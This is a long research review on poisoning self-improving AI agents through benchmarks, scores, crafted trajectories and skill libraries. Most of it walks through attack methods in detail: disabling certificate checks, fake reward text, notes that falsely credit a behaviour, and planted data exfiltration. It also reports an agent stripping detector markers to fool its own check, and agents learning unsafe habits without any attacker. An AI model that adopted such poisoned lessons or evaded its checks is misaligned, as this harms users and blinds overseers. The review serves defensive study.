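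Sonnet 4.5 refused to build insecure defaults in the DGM but adopted them in SICA and Hyperagents, which suggests that a model's caution in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Roesner and Kohno suspect that those two systems' open-ended improvement prompts explain the difference, but the systems vary in too many ways to be sure.

The seven contaminated agents also wrote insecure code for tasks that did not resemble the benchmark. In five further tasks, such as looking up a city's coordinates, the web request was a minor detail. The agents wrote insecure code in 101 of 105 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, and in 92 of 105 when the only hint was the web address. The code did what the task required, so a user who only checked that it worked would not have noticed the problem.

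SICA's reviewers did not stop the attack. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed turning the check off universally, and their objections concerned complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the rule remained unconditional. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. It approved the first insecure proposal, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half of the neutral solutions were insecure after that round. In the next round, it insisted on trying a verified connection first, and all the solutions were safe.

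Other flaws spread less reliably. A second benchmark led agents to skip the signature check on login tokens, which lets an attacker forge them. The altered DGM did so in 43 of 48 neutral solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. A third benchmark concerned unsafe loading of configuration files, which can let an attacker run code. The DGM chose the most dangerous method in 30 of 30 solutions, while Hyperagents (23 of 30) and SICA (9 of 30) chose a less dangerous one that is still weaker than necessary. The planted backdoor mostly failed to spread, appearing in 12 of 30 solutions after one DGM evolution and in none after any of the others. The agents tended to treat it as specific to the code they were working on, whereas turning off a certificate check is a habit that models have already learned from ordinary programming.

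Every task in these benchmarks was poisoned. A real attacker would probably want to hide a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of honest ones, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether so few would work. The three systems are also research prototypes, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production code written by these systems.

### Thompson's compiler and the self-editing agent

The paper takes its title from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a way to hide malicious behaviour in a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into the binary form a computer runs.

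The trick relies on the C compiler being written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson first showed how a compiler can pass on information that is no longer in its source. To add support for a new symbol, a programmer writes the symbol's numerical code into the source and compiles it once. The programmer can then remove the number from the source, because the binary already contains it.

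Thompson used the same mechanism for an attack. One change made the compiler recognise Unix's login program and add a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so another change made the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes back. Thompson could then compile once, install the result and delete every trace from the source. After that, clean source would produce an infected compiler, which would produce an infected login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

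The analogy holds in that a contaminated builder makes the next builder, and clean input doesn't remove the contamination. Roesner and Kohno tested this by letting one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark for the further evolution | Altered DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
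| Poisoned CertCheck | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean CertCheck | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval, a general test of secure coding, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark helped, and designing it required knowing what the poison was. Even with that benchmark, the DGM kept the insecure tool and SICA kept a conditional version of its instruction, while Hyperagents deleted the instruction.

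The malicious code in Thompson's compiler persists because the compiler puts it back. An evolved tool has no such mechanism. It persists because children inherit their parent's code and nothing prompts them to remove it, but it can disappear, as it did in Hyperagents.

Thompson's attack is also deterministic, but it requires someone to alter the compiler once. An attacker who poisons a benchmark doesn't need that access, but the result depends on how the particular model and program respond. Those responses led to 0 insecure solutions in one case and 30 in another.

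The analogy is weakest on visibility. Thompson argued that no inspection of the source would reveal the Trojan, whereas the DGM's insecure tool and the instructions in the other two systems are in readable files. Roesner and Kohno expect standard security scanners to find flaws this blatant. An operator can also return to an ancestor that predates the poisoned benchmark if the system has kept one, as the DGM does in its archive. The main difficulty for the operator is knowing that there is something to look for.

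### Corrupting the score

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the score without supplying the tasks. The clearest measurements come from prompt optimizers, which use a language model to repeatedly rewrite an assistant's standing instructions to raise a score. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the requests that such a program learns from with attacks on its feedback.

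GPT-4.1 was both the assistant and the optimizer. The optimizer had instructions to make the assistant more helpful, and over 50 rounds it saw harmful requests, the assistant's replies and a score for each reply. Zhao and colleagues then measured attack success as the share of 300 other harmful requests that the assistant answered harmfully. They report the increase in attack success from the starting point to the worst round, a cautious choice because an operator might stop at any round.

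Harmful requests alone lowered attack success by 0.02, as the optimizer responded by telling the assistant to put safety first. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, without telling the optimizer, attack success rose by 0.48, to more than half of the requests. With a second optimizer that used a different method, it rose by 0.45. An attacker could make this switch by compromising an outside scoring service or the people who rate the replies.

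In a third attack, the attacker has no access to the score but adds text that looks like a score to each poisoned request, high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The optimizer treated these fake scores as real feedback, and attack success rose by 0.23. It still rose by 0.10 when only a tenth of the requests were poisoned.

An attacker who controls only the requests is less dangerous than one who also controls the feedback, but how much less depends on what the genuine score measures. The default helpfulness score came from a model that seems to have counted safety as part of being helpful. When the score measured correctness instead, harmful requests alone raised attack success by 0.18, and adding fake rewards raised it by 0.48.

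As a defence, Zhao and colleagues marked where each request began and ended, so that the optimizer could tell a user's text from genuine feedback. This reduced the effect of fake rewards from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. The measure is easy to add, but they tested it only with the default score and against an attacker who did not try to get around it. It also can't help when the genuine score is corrupt. Benchmark logs also put task text next to test results, so the diagnosis step in a self-modifying agent may mistake one for the other, although neither paper tested this.

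*CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on systems in which several organisations improve a prompt together without sharing their data. Each participant sends a revised prompt to a server, which merges the revisions and returns the result for another round. A malicious participant optimises its prompt to cause subtle errors, survive merging and resemble an honest revision. When one participant in three was malicious, accuracy fell in all fifteen combinations of three models and five sets of questions, by 3 to 63 percentage points and by about 22 on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3-32B on biomedical questions, from 81% to 18%. The attack still lowered accuracy on those questions when only one participant in fifteen was malicious.

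Four existing detectors, which examine each revision on its own, gave inconsistent protection and sometimes made matters worse. Liao and colleagues had more success with a merging step that compares the combined prompt with the original task description and removes whatever doesn't serve the task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the biomedical questions, that step raised accuracy under attack from 17% to 47%, compared with 72% without an attack.

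### Why selection misses what the benchmark does not measure

Let J(a) be agent a's benchmark score, and let a′ be the same agent with an added flaw. If no test detects the flaw, J(a′) = J(a), and a rule that selects only by score ranks the two agents equally. If the flaw helps the agent pass, J(a′) > J(a), and the rule favours the flawed agent. The rule selects against the flaw only when it lowers the agent's score, so that J(a′) < J(a).

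When the contaminated agents evolved further, clean CertCheck neither rewarded nor penalised their insecure code, so the code stayed. The poisoned version rewarded it, and the purpose-built benchmark penalised it. CWEval should have penalised it too, but a security test can do that only if it triggers the insecure behaviour. CWEval's added task didn't mention HTTPS, and the DGM's agent passed about half the time by not calling the insecure tool.

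Developers usually guard against overfitting by holding some tasks back for a final check. This works when an agent has learned tricks for individual tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes one such case.

It reports that evolving the program around a model improved scores on the tasks used for tuning but brought no average gain on unseen command-line tasks.

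Held-out tasks are less useful against a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark, because it works on them too. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes this problem in OfficeQA Full, a benchmark of questions answered from U.S. Treasury Bulletins, where the model that revises the agent's program can write such a shortcut into the code. CertCheck has the same problem because all its servers have self-signed certificates. An agent that learned to turn off the certificate check on four tasks would also pass a held-out fifth.

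Training a model's weights can have the same weakness. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines a training method that scores each output mainly on its format and final answer, then applies that single score to the whole output. Malicious text inside a correct solution is therefore reinforced as much as the solution itself.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that selection will actively favour agents that appear safe in testing but act unsafely in use. It argues that real safety lowers performance somewhat, while openly unsafe agents fail the safety checks, so agents that are safe only during testing have an advantage. This depends on safety lowering performance and on agents behaving differently in testing and in use. The simpler problem, that an agent can have a flaw the tests don't measure, requires neither condition. It doesn't require an attacker either,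 because an agent can pick up such a flaw by accident.

Adding the missing property to the score helps only if the agent can't tamper with the measurement. Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to reduce a fault in which the model wrote made-up tool calls and results instead of using its tools. The agent's code added special markers to real tool calls, and the detector searched the model's text for those markers, which would appear there if the model was imitating real calls. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still made up tool calls, but the detector could no longer detect them.

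## Crafted trajectories that are distilled into skills

An attacker who can't tamper with the score may still be able to write the trajectories that the victim agent distils into skills. Unlike a poisoned task, a finished trajectory doesn't depend on the victim's solver to produce the planted behaviour, because it can already show an agent carrying out that behaviour and completing its task.

Two attacks published in August 2026 use crafted records. *PoisonedEvolution*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, mixes a few of them with benign ones and measures how often the planted behaviour gets into the skill. *SkillJack*, by Ying, Wu and colleagues, examines whether a reviewer can still recognise the behaviour once it is in the skill, whether agents load it in later tasks, and whether deleting the original record removes it.

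### Who can add records to the pool

Lin and colleagues point out that both attacks need write access to the experience that the evolver reads. An ordinary user of a hosted agent doesn't have this access, but a member of a SkillClaw group may. According to Ma and colleagues' README for the software, a member joins by giving the client the address and keys of the group's shared storage. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list other ways to get such access: fake accounts, compromised logging, contributions to a task collection, and outside systems whose output ends up in the traces.

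The README also documents a command that uploads a member's own skills to the shared store. If a group allows this, a dishonest member can bypass the evolver. Poisoned records are more useful to an attacker when the operator has blocked direct uploads. Alibaba Cloud's *SkillClaw × Nacos* describes a set-up like this, where agents can only read skills and every generated skill goes through draft and review stages before release.

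### Three conditions for poisoning a skill

In PoisonedEvolution, the attacker starts with the record of a real task they have completed. They keep the request, the files and the outcome, shorten the rest, and add a step at a point where it would seem natural. The other users' records stay as they were. For the added behaviour to end up in the skill, three conditions must hold:

- Inclusion: the poisoned records pass any filter and reach the evolver.
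- Attribution: the evolver treats the behaviour as a reusable lesson, not as noise, an accident or unsafe advice.
- Realization: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the text of the new skill.

Together, these conditions make up what Lin and colleagues call Induction, the first of the four stages in BadEvolve.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues identify Attribution as the bottleneck. An evolver must pick out the few steps in a long record that are worth repeating, and it tends to discard anything that looks like an accident or one user's habit. The planted behaviour must therefore seem to have caused the result. In a successful record, the agent meets an obstacle, performs the behaviour, and then completes the task. In a failed record, the absence of the behaviour seems to explain the failure, so the evolver adopts the behaviour as the fix.

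Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested three ways of presenting the same behaviour, with 25 learning runs for each. The behaviour reached the skill in 8 runs when they inserted it at a single point in otherwise clean evidence, in 11 when they split it across records without giving it a clear purpose, and in all 25 when they tied it to the outcome of the task.

A similar comparison for Realization gave 18 of 25 for a broadly worded instruction, 0 for a cue placed outside the main workflow, and 25 for an instruction written in terms of the spreadsheet task. The versions differed in both wording and position, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

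### Results on SkillClaw

The main test used SkillClaw and its spreadsheet skill. In each run, the evolver did one round of learning from 30 records of different tasks, three of them poisoned. The planted behaviours represented four kinds of harm: leaking data, deleting files, fetching software packages from the attacker's source, and turning off safety checks. A run counted as a success if the skill contained new text describing both the planted action and its target or context.

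By this measure, 546 of 600 runs succeeded, or 91.0%. The table shows the number of successes in 25 runs for each combination.

| Model used as evolver | Leaking data | Deleting files | Package source | Turning off checks | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95 |
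| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.5 account for 25 of the 26 failures on package sources. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that evolvers can more easily dismiss a change of package source as unrelated set-up advice, whereas cleaning up files or adjusting a check looks like normal spreadsheet procedure. The attack also worked in 490 of 600 runs, across four models, when the library had no spreadsheet skill and the evolver had to decide to create one.

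The planted behaviours were milder than the harms they represented. For example, the file-deletion test limited the clean-up to a harmless temporary path, and the package source was a local address. An evolver might be less likely to store an instruction to delete users' original files, so the 91% success rate may be too high for openly destructive behaviour.

### Repetition matters more than the attacker's share

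The behaviour reached the skill in 5 of 25 runs when one record in a batch of 30 was poisoned, in 21 runs when two were, and in all 25 when three were. Chen, Jiang and colleagues then kept three poisoned records and varied the number of honest ones. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with a batch of 10 and in 22 of 25 with a batch of 100.

In two of these tests, the attacker supplied about 3% of the records. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with one record out of 30, and 88% of the time with three out of 100. This is likely because honest records omit the planted step without contradicting it, so adding more of them does little to discredit it.

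Large shared pools therefore look less safe than the tests of poisoned tasks might suggest. The smallest poisoned share reported in those tests was an eighth, whereas three per cent was enough here. However, this result comes from one model, and the pool never exceeded 100 records. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tried a single poisoned record in 100, and the attack failed in all five runs. Five runs are too few to show that the larger pool helped, because an attack that works one time in five would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

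### Learning from failures in Trace2Skill

In Trace2Skill, Ni and colleagues put more steps between a record and the skill by using separate analysts and repeated merges. The analysts that read failures can inspect files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. The system leaves out any failure whose cause the analysts can't explain.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave this system three poisoned records of failed tasks and 27 unpoisoned ones. The behaviour reached the skill in 369 of 600 runs (61.5%). Leaving out unexplained failures guards against guesswork but may also favour an attacker whose records include an explanation.

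Success rates varied widely with the kind of harm. File deletion got through in 124 of 150 runs, the package source in 116, data leaks in 101 and turning off checks in only 28. On SkillClaw, turning off checks had been the easiest behaviour to plant, succeeding 146 times in 150. Chen, Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each system learns. An analyst looking for the missing step that made a task fail has little reason to choose a weaker safety check, whereas a summary of successful sessions can present the same change as part of the routine. A scanner tuned to the harms that get through on one system may therefore miss those that get through on another.

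### From skill text to harm

PoisonedEvolution's success rates measure what the evolver wrote. Chen, Jiang and colleagues didn't have an agent carry out the planted instructions, so the results don't show whether a solver would load the skill and follow it. Even if it did, a permission system might block the action, although the instruction would stay in the skill.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues also switched off SkillClaw's session-quality judge and its pre-publication check. According to the README, that check is optional and off by default, and the standard engine sends accepted skills straight to the shared store.

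Turning validation on could make the attack much harder. In the six-day trial by Ma and colleagues, the overnight check accepted only 6 of the 19 proposals that contained new skill text. Under a rule that accepts only improvements, a poisoned edit would normally have to improve performance to be accepted.

It is unclear whether PoisonedEvolution's edits would do so. With one of its poisoned skills, an agent fully solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 when it had no skill. That difference could be due to chance. The overnight check also makes a different comparison, between the new skill and the current one.

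When a SkillClaw group turns on validation, members who opt in test candidate skills on their own machines, and the README's example settings require only one approval. A dishonest member could presumably end up reviewing a skill they had poisoned.

### How distillation hides the purpose of a record

SkillJack tests two other systems. SkillX breaks trajectories into small functional skills, while Anything2Skill compiles documents and logs into structured ones. Ying and colleagues gave both systems the same 150 records of tasks done in simulated apps, such as playing music and sending payments. Of these, 65 disguised a harmful action with an innocent-looking purpose, 65 described similar actions in openly malicious terms, and 20 were clean. In one disguised record, the agent backs up a user's music library but sends the copy to an outside address.

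The study describes three properties of the process. The first is "sanitization whitewashing", in which distillation makes a harmful record harder to recognise. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill, the share flagged fell from 100% of the records to 44.4% of the skills.

Part of the drop on SkillX may occur because SkillX made about four skills from each record, and some of them are harmless, such as one that lists a user's songs. If only one skill in four contained the harmful step, even a perfect judge would flag only 25% of them. Anything2Skill produced roughly one skill per record, so its drop to 44.4% is the fairer comparison, although it is based on only 27 records.

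Names and descriptions explain some of the remaining effect. The judge flagged 36.7% of 30 SkillX skills when it was given only their content, but 10.0% when it was also given their names and documentation. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 46.7% and 26.7%. Distillation gives each skill a tidy name and a plausible description, which seem to make the judge less likely to flag the steps.

The disguise also affected whether Anything2Skill turned a record into a skill. It did so for 27 of the 65 disguised records and none of the openly malicious ones. SkillX made skills from practically every record, whatever its wording. Both systems can build a skill from a single record, so the attacker doesn't need the repetition that PoisonedEvolution depends on.

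Anything2Skill has another mode that uses only the user's messages as evidence and ignores the agent's actions. This mode made skills from just 7 of the 65 disguised records, because the attackers had put the harmful step among the agent's actions. It would not stop an attacker who can also write the user's messages.

### Reaching later tasks and outliving the record

The second property, "cross-layer promotion", means that a record of one event becomes a skill the system can select for later tasks. On SkillX, 56.2% of 32 tasks chosen to match the attacks led to a skill that counted as harmful, compared with 20.0% of 15 ordinary tasks. The rate ranged from 28.6% for unauthorised payments to 75.0% for gathering a user's passwords and access rights. On Anything2Skill, 89.2% of 65 matching tasks led to such a skill.

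Poisoned skills made up 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX test library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library, far more than a normal library would contain. On Anything2Skill, the search returned a malicious skill for 95.0% of ordinary tasks, but the library had no clean skills to return. The results show that the system can select distilled skills for later tasks, but not how often it would pick a malicious skill from a mostly clean library.

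The measure of harm is also indirect. Ying and colleagues counted a task as a success for the attacker if a test combining a pattern matcher with the language-model judge found the selected skill harmful. A skill disguised well enough to evade both would not have counted. The skills that escaped detection are therefore probably not exactly the ones that counted as harmful, and the study doesn't establish how many were both hidden and dangerous. In a small additional test that came closer to real behaviour, the model wrote code containing a dangerous operation in three of four poisoned tasks and in neither of two clean ones, but nobody ran the code against a live service.

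DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the extracting, selecting and judging in these tests, so another model might give quite different results.

The third property, "persistence isolation", means a skill can remain after the record it came from is deleted. Ying and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. The attack succeeded on 17 when the agent had the poisoned record in its context, and on 10 when it had only the skills. After they deleted the records, it succeeded on 8. The reported persistence rate of 80.0% is these 8 successes divided by the 10 with only the skills.

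Deleting the records didn't change the skill library, because the library is separate from them and nothing removes a skill when its source disappears. The two lost cases may therefore reflect variation between runs rather than any effect of the deletion. Cleaning up the library would require a link from each skill to its source sessions, which Alibaba Cloud lists as a planned feature for SkillClaw.

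### A re-test with much lower success rates

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried both attacks on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, with nine attempts for each combination. PoisonedEvolution never got the complete behaviour into a skill, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine PoisonedEvolution attempts. SkillJack succeeded in three of nine attempts on Trace2Skill and in none on AutoSkill.

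If PoisonedEvolution had kept its 61.5% success rate on Trace2Skill, the chance of nine straight failures would have been less than 1 in 5,000. The failures must therefore have come from differences between the two tests rather than from luck. Zhang, He and colleagues were also introducing a rival attack that uses records containing nothing malicious, so they had less reason to make the older attacks work as well as possible. AutoSkill is still vulnerable to some crafted records, since the conversations that Kim and colleagues planted left harmful skills in it.

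In a larger comparison, Zhang, He and colleagues adapted both attacks to a less conspicuous goal: teaching the agent a shortcut that is valid for some tasks but wrong for others. Each attack used 15 records selected by the attacker, with no other users' records mixed in. An attack succeeded on a question if the agent had answered it correctly after learning from clean records but now gave a wrong answer that matched the shortcut.

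The adapted PoisonedEvolution's success rate varied widely. In a test of recognising paraphrases on Trace2Skill, it succeeded on 93.6% of questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 19.4% with Qwen 3.8 Flash and 3.8% with GPT-5.5. On AutoSkill, it succeeded on 13.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Attacks generally succeeded more often with more records, but not at a steady rate. On the same paraphrase test with Trace2Skill and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the adapted SkillJack's success rate rose from 0% with five records to 2.9% with ten and 84.4% with fifteen. PoisonedEvolution's jump between one record and two may therefore be specific to the evolver and task in that test. An operator can't treat two or three records as a general threshold, or assume that a system that resisted five records will resist fifteen.

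### Why a good learner keeps recurring poison

The systems in these tests already try to avoid learning from chance events. SkillClaw's evolver leaves a skill unchanged when the evidence is weak, and Ma and colleagues argue that one user's sessions rarely contain enough information to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk. Trace2Skill's merging step favours recurring edits for a similar reason. These rules block some attacks, as the low success rate for a single poisoned record shows.

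The rules rest on a sound statistical argument. Suppose a useless step has a 5% chance of seeming helpful in any one honest record. If three particular records are independent, the chance that it seems helpful in all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A step that looks useful in all three is therefore probably useful. But if one person wrote all three records, they could have repeated the step, and the second and third records add no evidence.

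A learner that ignored repetition couldn't tell a lesson from an accident. Requiring more repetitions wouldn't solve the problem either, and it could hurt honest users more than the attacker. A useful lesson about a rare fault may appear in only two sessions a month, while an attacker can submit as many records as the system accepts. Counting independent contributors would fit the statistical argument better, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues piloted a gate based on that idea, but an attacker with several accounts could still pose as several independent contributors.

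Even records from different honest users stop being independent once their agents share a skill. If those agents load a poisoned skill and follow it, the planted behaviour will appear in the next batch of records, from people who have no connection to the attacker. The evolver could then count these records as new evidence for the skill, even though the skill caused the behaviour. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility, but they stopped after one round of learning, so nobody knows how quickly this feedback loop would grow.

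## Correct experiences that teach the wrong lesson

PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack put a harmful step into the record, where a careful reviewer might notice it. Two other attacks use records in which the agent's method is right for the recorded task but causes harm when the agent later applies it to tasks for which it is wrong.

A sound stored rule limits a method to tasks on which it works. These attacks try to extend the rule to tasks on which the method fails. Checking whether the original record is correct won't reveal this, because the record comes from a task on which the method works.

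### OEP: a special case and an imagined disaster

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, describe Obsessive Experience Poisoning, an attack on agents that reflect on past work and store the resulting rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't see or edit the agent's memory. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker finds an unusual task on which an unusual method gives the right answer. The same method must fail on most ordinary tasks.
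2. The attacker adds a consequence, a plausible account of the disaster that follows if the agent does not use the method.
3. The attacker submits several such cases in normal conversations, and the agent's own reflection turns them into a general rule.

In one example, an agent books a beach holiday without checking the forecast, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, it books a ski trip without checking the forecast, and a blizzard traps the skier. The agent concludes that it must check the weather before booking any travel. When a user later needs a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent calls a weather service first, although no forecast would change the booking.

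That mistake wastes a call, but the medical version is more serious. The agent learned from cases about overlooked emergencies to favour whichever diagnosis has the worst consequences. Given an exam question about a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, it chose dengue because dengue is more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues injected ten cases per subject and tested the agents on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tool-use requests. For a simple agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 40.3% in maths and from 87.1% to 42.9% in medicine. The attack success rate, the share of all questions the agent got wrong only because of the attack, was 59.1% in maths and 52.0% in medicine. The rate for tool use was 71.9%, but it counts requests on which the agent took needless extra steps, which is a milder failure.

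GPT-5.4, running in the open-source agent OpenClaw, dropped from 98.9% to 28.6% in maths but only from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they reflect better and follow the resulting rules more faithfully. GPT-4o was indeed easier to attack than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, whose rates were around 30%. The GPT-5.4 result supports this less strongly because the framework changed along with the model.

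Most of the attack's success comes from the imagined disaster. When the attacker supplied only the task and its correct solution, the attack succeeded in 10% to 18% of cases. Adding the consequence raised this to between 52% and 72%. In eight of the ten injected cases, a standard method led to a bad outcome. OEP's records are "clean" in that they contain no malicious instruction and no wrong solution, but the hurricane never happened. An agent that learned only from outcomes it had observed itself would have much less reason to adopt the rule.

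The attack also depends on how much of the batch that the agent reflects on comes from the attacker rather than from ordinary experience. It had little effect when the attacker's share was small, and it worked best when the attacker's cases made up the whole batch.

Without a defence, OEP succeeded 59.1% of the time on the maths problems, ranking third of the five attacks that Wang and colleagues compared. Direct prompt injection succeeded 97.7% of the time, and MINJA, which plants memories through ordinary queries, succeeded 68.9% of the time. Two other attacks on stored memories, MemoryGraft and AgentPoison, reached 52.6% and 46.3%. When a language model audited the requests and memories, all four rival attacks fell below 15%, while OEP still succeeded 40.3% of the time. The auditor was instructed to reject rules from special cases "masquerading as general principles", but it evidently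 had trouble recognising such rules just by reading them.

### SkillPoison: real successes with a misleading explanation

Alongside their re-test of PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack, Zhang and colleagues introduced SkillPoison, a rival attack that requires no failed runs. The attacker chooses up to 15 successful runs for the agent to learn from and may attach notes to them, but can't change what happened in a run, its output or its verification result. This is more access than an ordinary user has, so the attack would suit someone who curates the examples a company's agent learns from.

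The method again has three stages. The attacker first looks for successful runs in which the target behaviour already occurs and affects the result. Zhang and colleagues measure this effect as

R = Edit(z, z′) / |z|

where z is the original output, z′ is the output when an alternative replaces the behaviour, Edit counts the differences between them, and |z| is the length of the original. A run qualifies if R is high enough and the original output meets the task's requirements.

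Next, for each run, a language model writes a note that credits the behaviour with the success and describes what would have changed without it. Finally, the attacker picks runs from several task categories, so that the behaviour looks like the common factor.

One example uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables. When a program filters a table, the remaining rows keep their original numbers. Some tasks need those numbers and others need new ones. The attacker collected runs in which renumbering was correct, and the evolver wrote a skill with the instruction to renumber rows after filtering, grouping or selecting them. On a later task that needed the original numbers, the agent's program ran without an error but returned the wrong table. The agent solved the same task without the attack.

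Zhang and colleagues tested SkillPoison on two evolution systems with three models. The table gives the attack success rate with 15 records. This rate is the percentage of otherwise correct answers that the planted behaviour made wrong.

| Model | System | Does one sentence follow from another? | Do two sentences mean the same? | Pandas code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoSkill | 73.7 | 17.9 | 30.6 |
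| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trace2Skill | 71.1 | 95.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | AutoSkill | 84.0 | 64.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Trace2Skill | 78.0 | 24.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | AutoSkill | 34.0 | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Trace2Skill | 26.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 95.71% is the highest of these 18 results, but SkillPoison still beat both PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack in 16 of the 18 settings. However, the planted shortcut gives the wrong answer on every question in the first test, so the rates there show what happens outside V. Accuracy would fall less in everyday work.

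An adapted version of OEP reached only 0% to 20.5% in the same comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison allowed each attack 15 successful runs, whereas most of OEP's own cases describe failures.

The attacker's notes matter as much as the runs. On the first test with AutoSkill, the full attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 24%. Without the notes, accuracy was 96%, so the successful runs did no damage by themselves. Removing only the statement about what would have happened without the behaviour cut the attack success rate from 73.7% to 1.0% on AutoSkill and from 71.1% to 34.0% on Trace2Skill. So in both OEP and SkillPoison, much of the false lesson comes from the attacker's explanation of why a method matters.

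A note's explanation of an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one run, the agent correctly judged that two sentences had the same meaning, but the explanation in the note was that they contained the same words. Sentences with the same words can differ in meaning, as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" do.

Wang and colleagues compare OEP to clean-label poisoning, an older attack on image classifiers. In that attack, the attacker adds correctly labeled training pictures with subtly altered pixels, so that the trained model misclassifies a chosen picture. OEP and SkillPoison also use correct examples, but they need no hidden alteration, because the error comes from the agent applying too widely a lesson that anyone can read.

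### The same failure without an attacker

Agents also draw such lessons from ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution", meaning self-editing that causes unintended harm. They found it in all four parts of an agent that they examined.

| Part that changed | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero and AgentGen, which train models on self-generated tasks | Safety scores fell for every model tested |
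| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents on eight models that built a tool and then reused it | On average, 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely |
| Workflow | AFlow, which redesigns the sequence of steps an agent follows | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

AFlow produced a harmless-looking workflow that generates three answers and combines them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one when the request itself was harmful.

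The closest parallel to OEP is a simulated customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From that experience it learned that refunds earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. Every fact in the record was true, but the rule the agent drew from it did not account for the company's interests.

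Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories of this kind by hand. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. This result measures how readily models follow a bad precedent, not how often bad precedents arise. In a separate test that did simulate an attacker, the researchers planted malicious code in copies of popular software projects. The model that refused most often declined to turn those projects into tools only 7.3% of the time.

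*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test without an attacker. The researchers let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models. On a set of harmful browser tasks, it went from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

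Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because records of finished tasks show how to proceed but never when to stop. Continuing until the task was done was right in every record the agents had, but it is wrong when the task is harmful. Adding records of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

### How unsafe successes become skills

*Practice Makes Unsafe* traces a harmful procedure from the task that produced it to a later task that reuses it. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control system Git. The hook sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an address described as the team's. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a fresh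 copy of the project, and the agent writes one that sends the files to the outside address.

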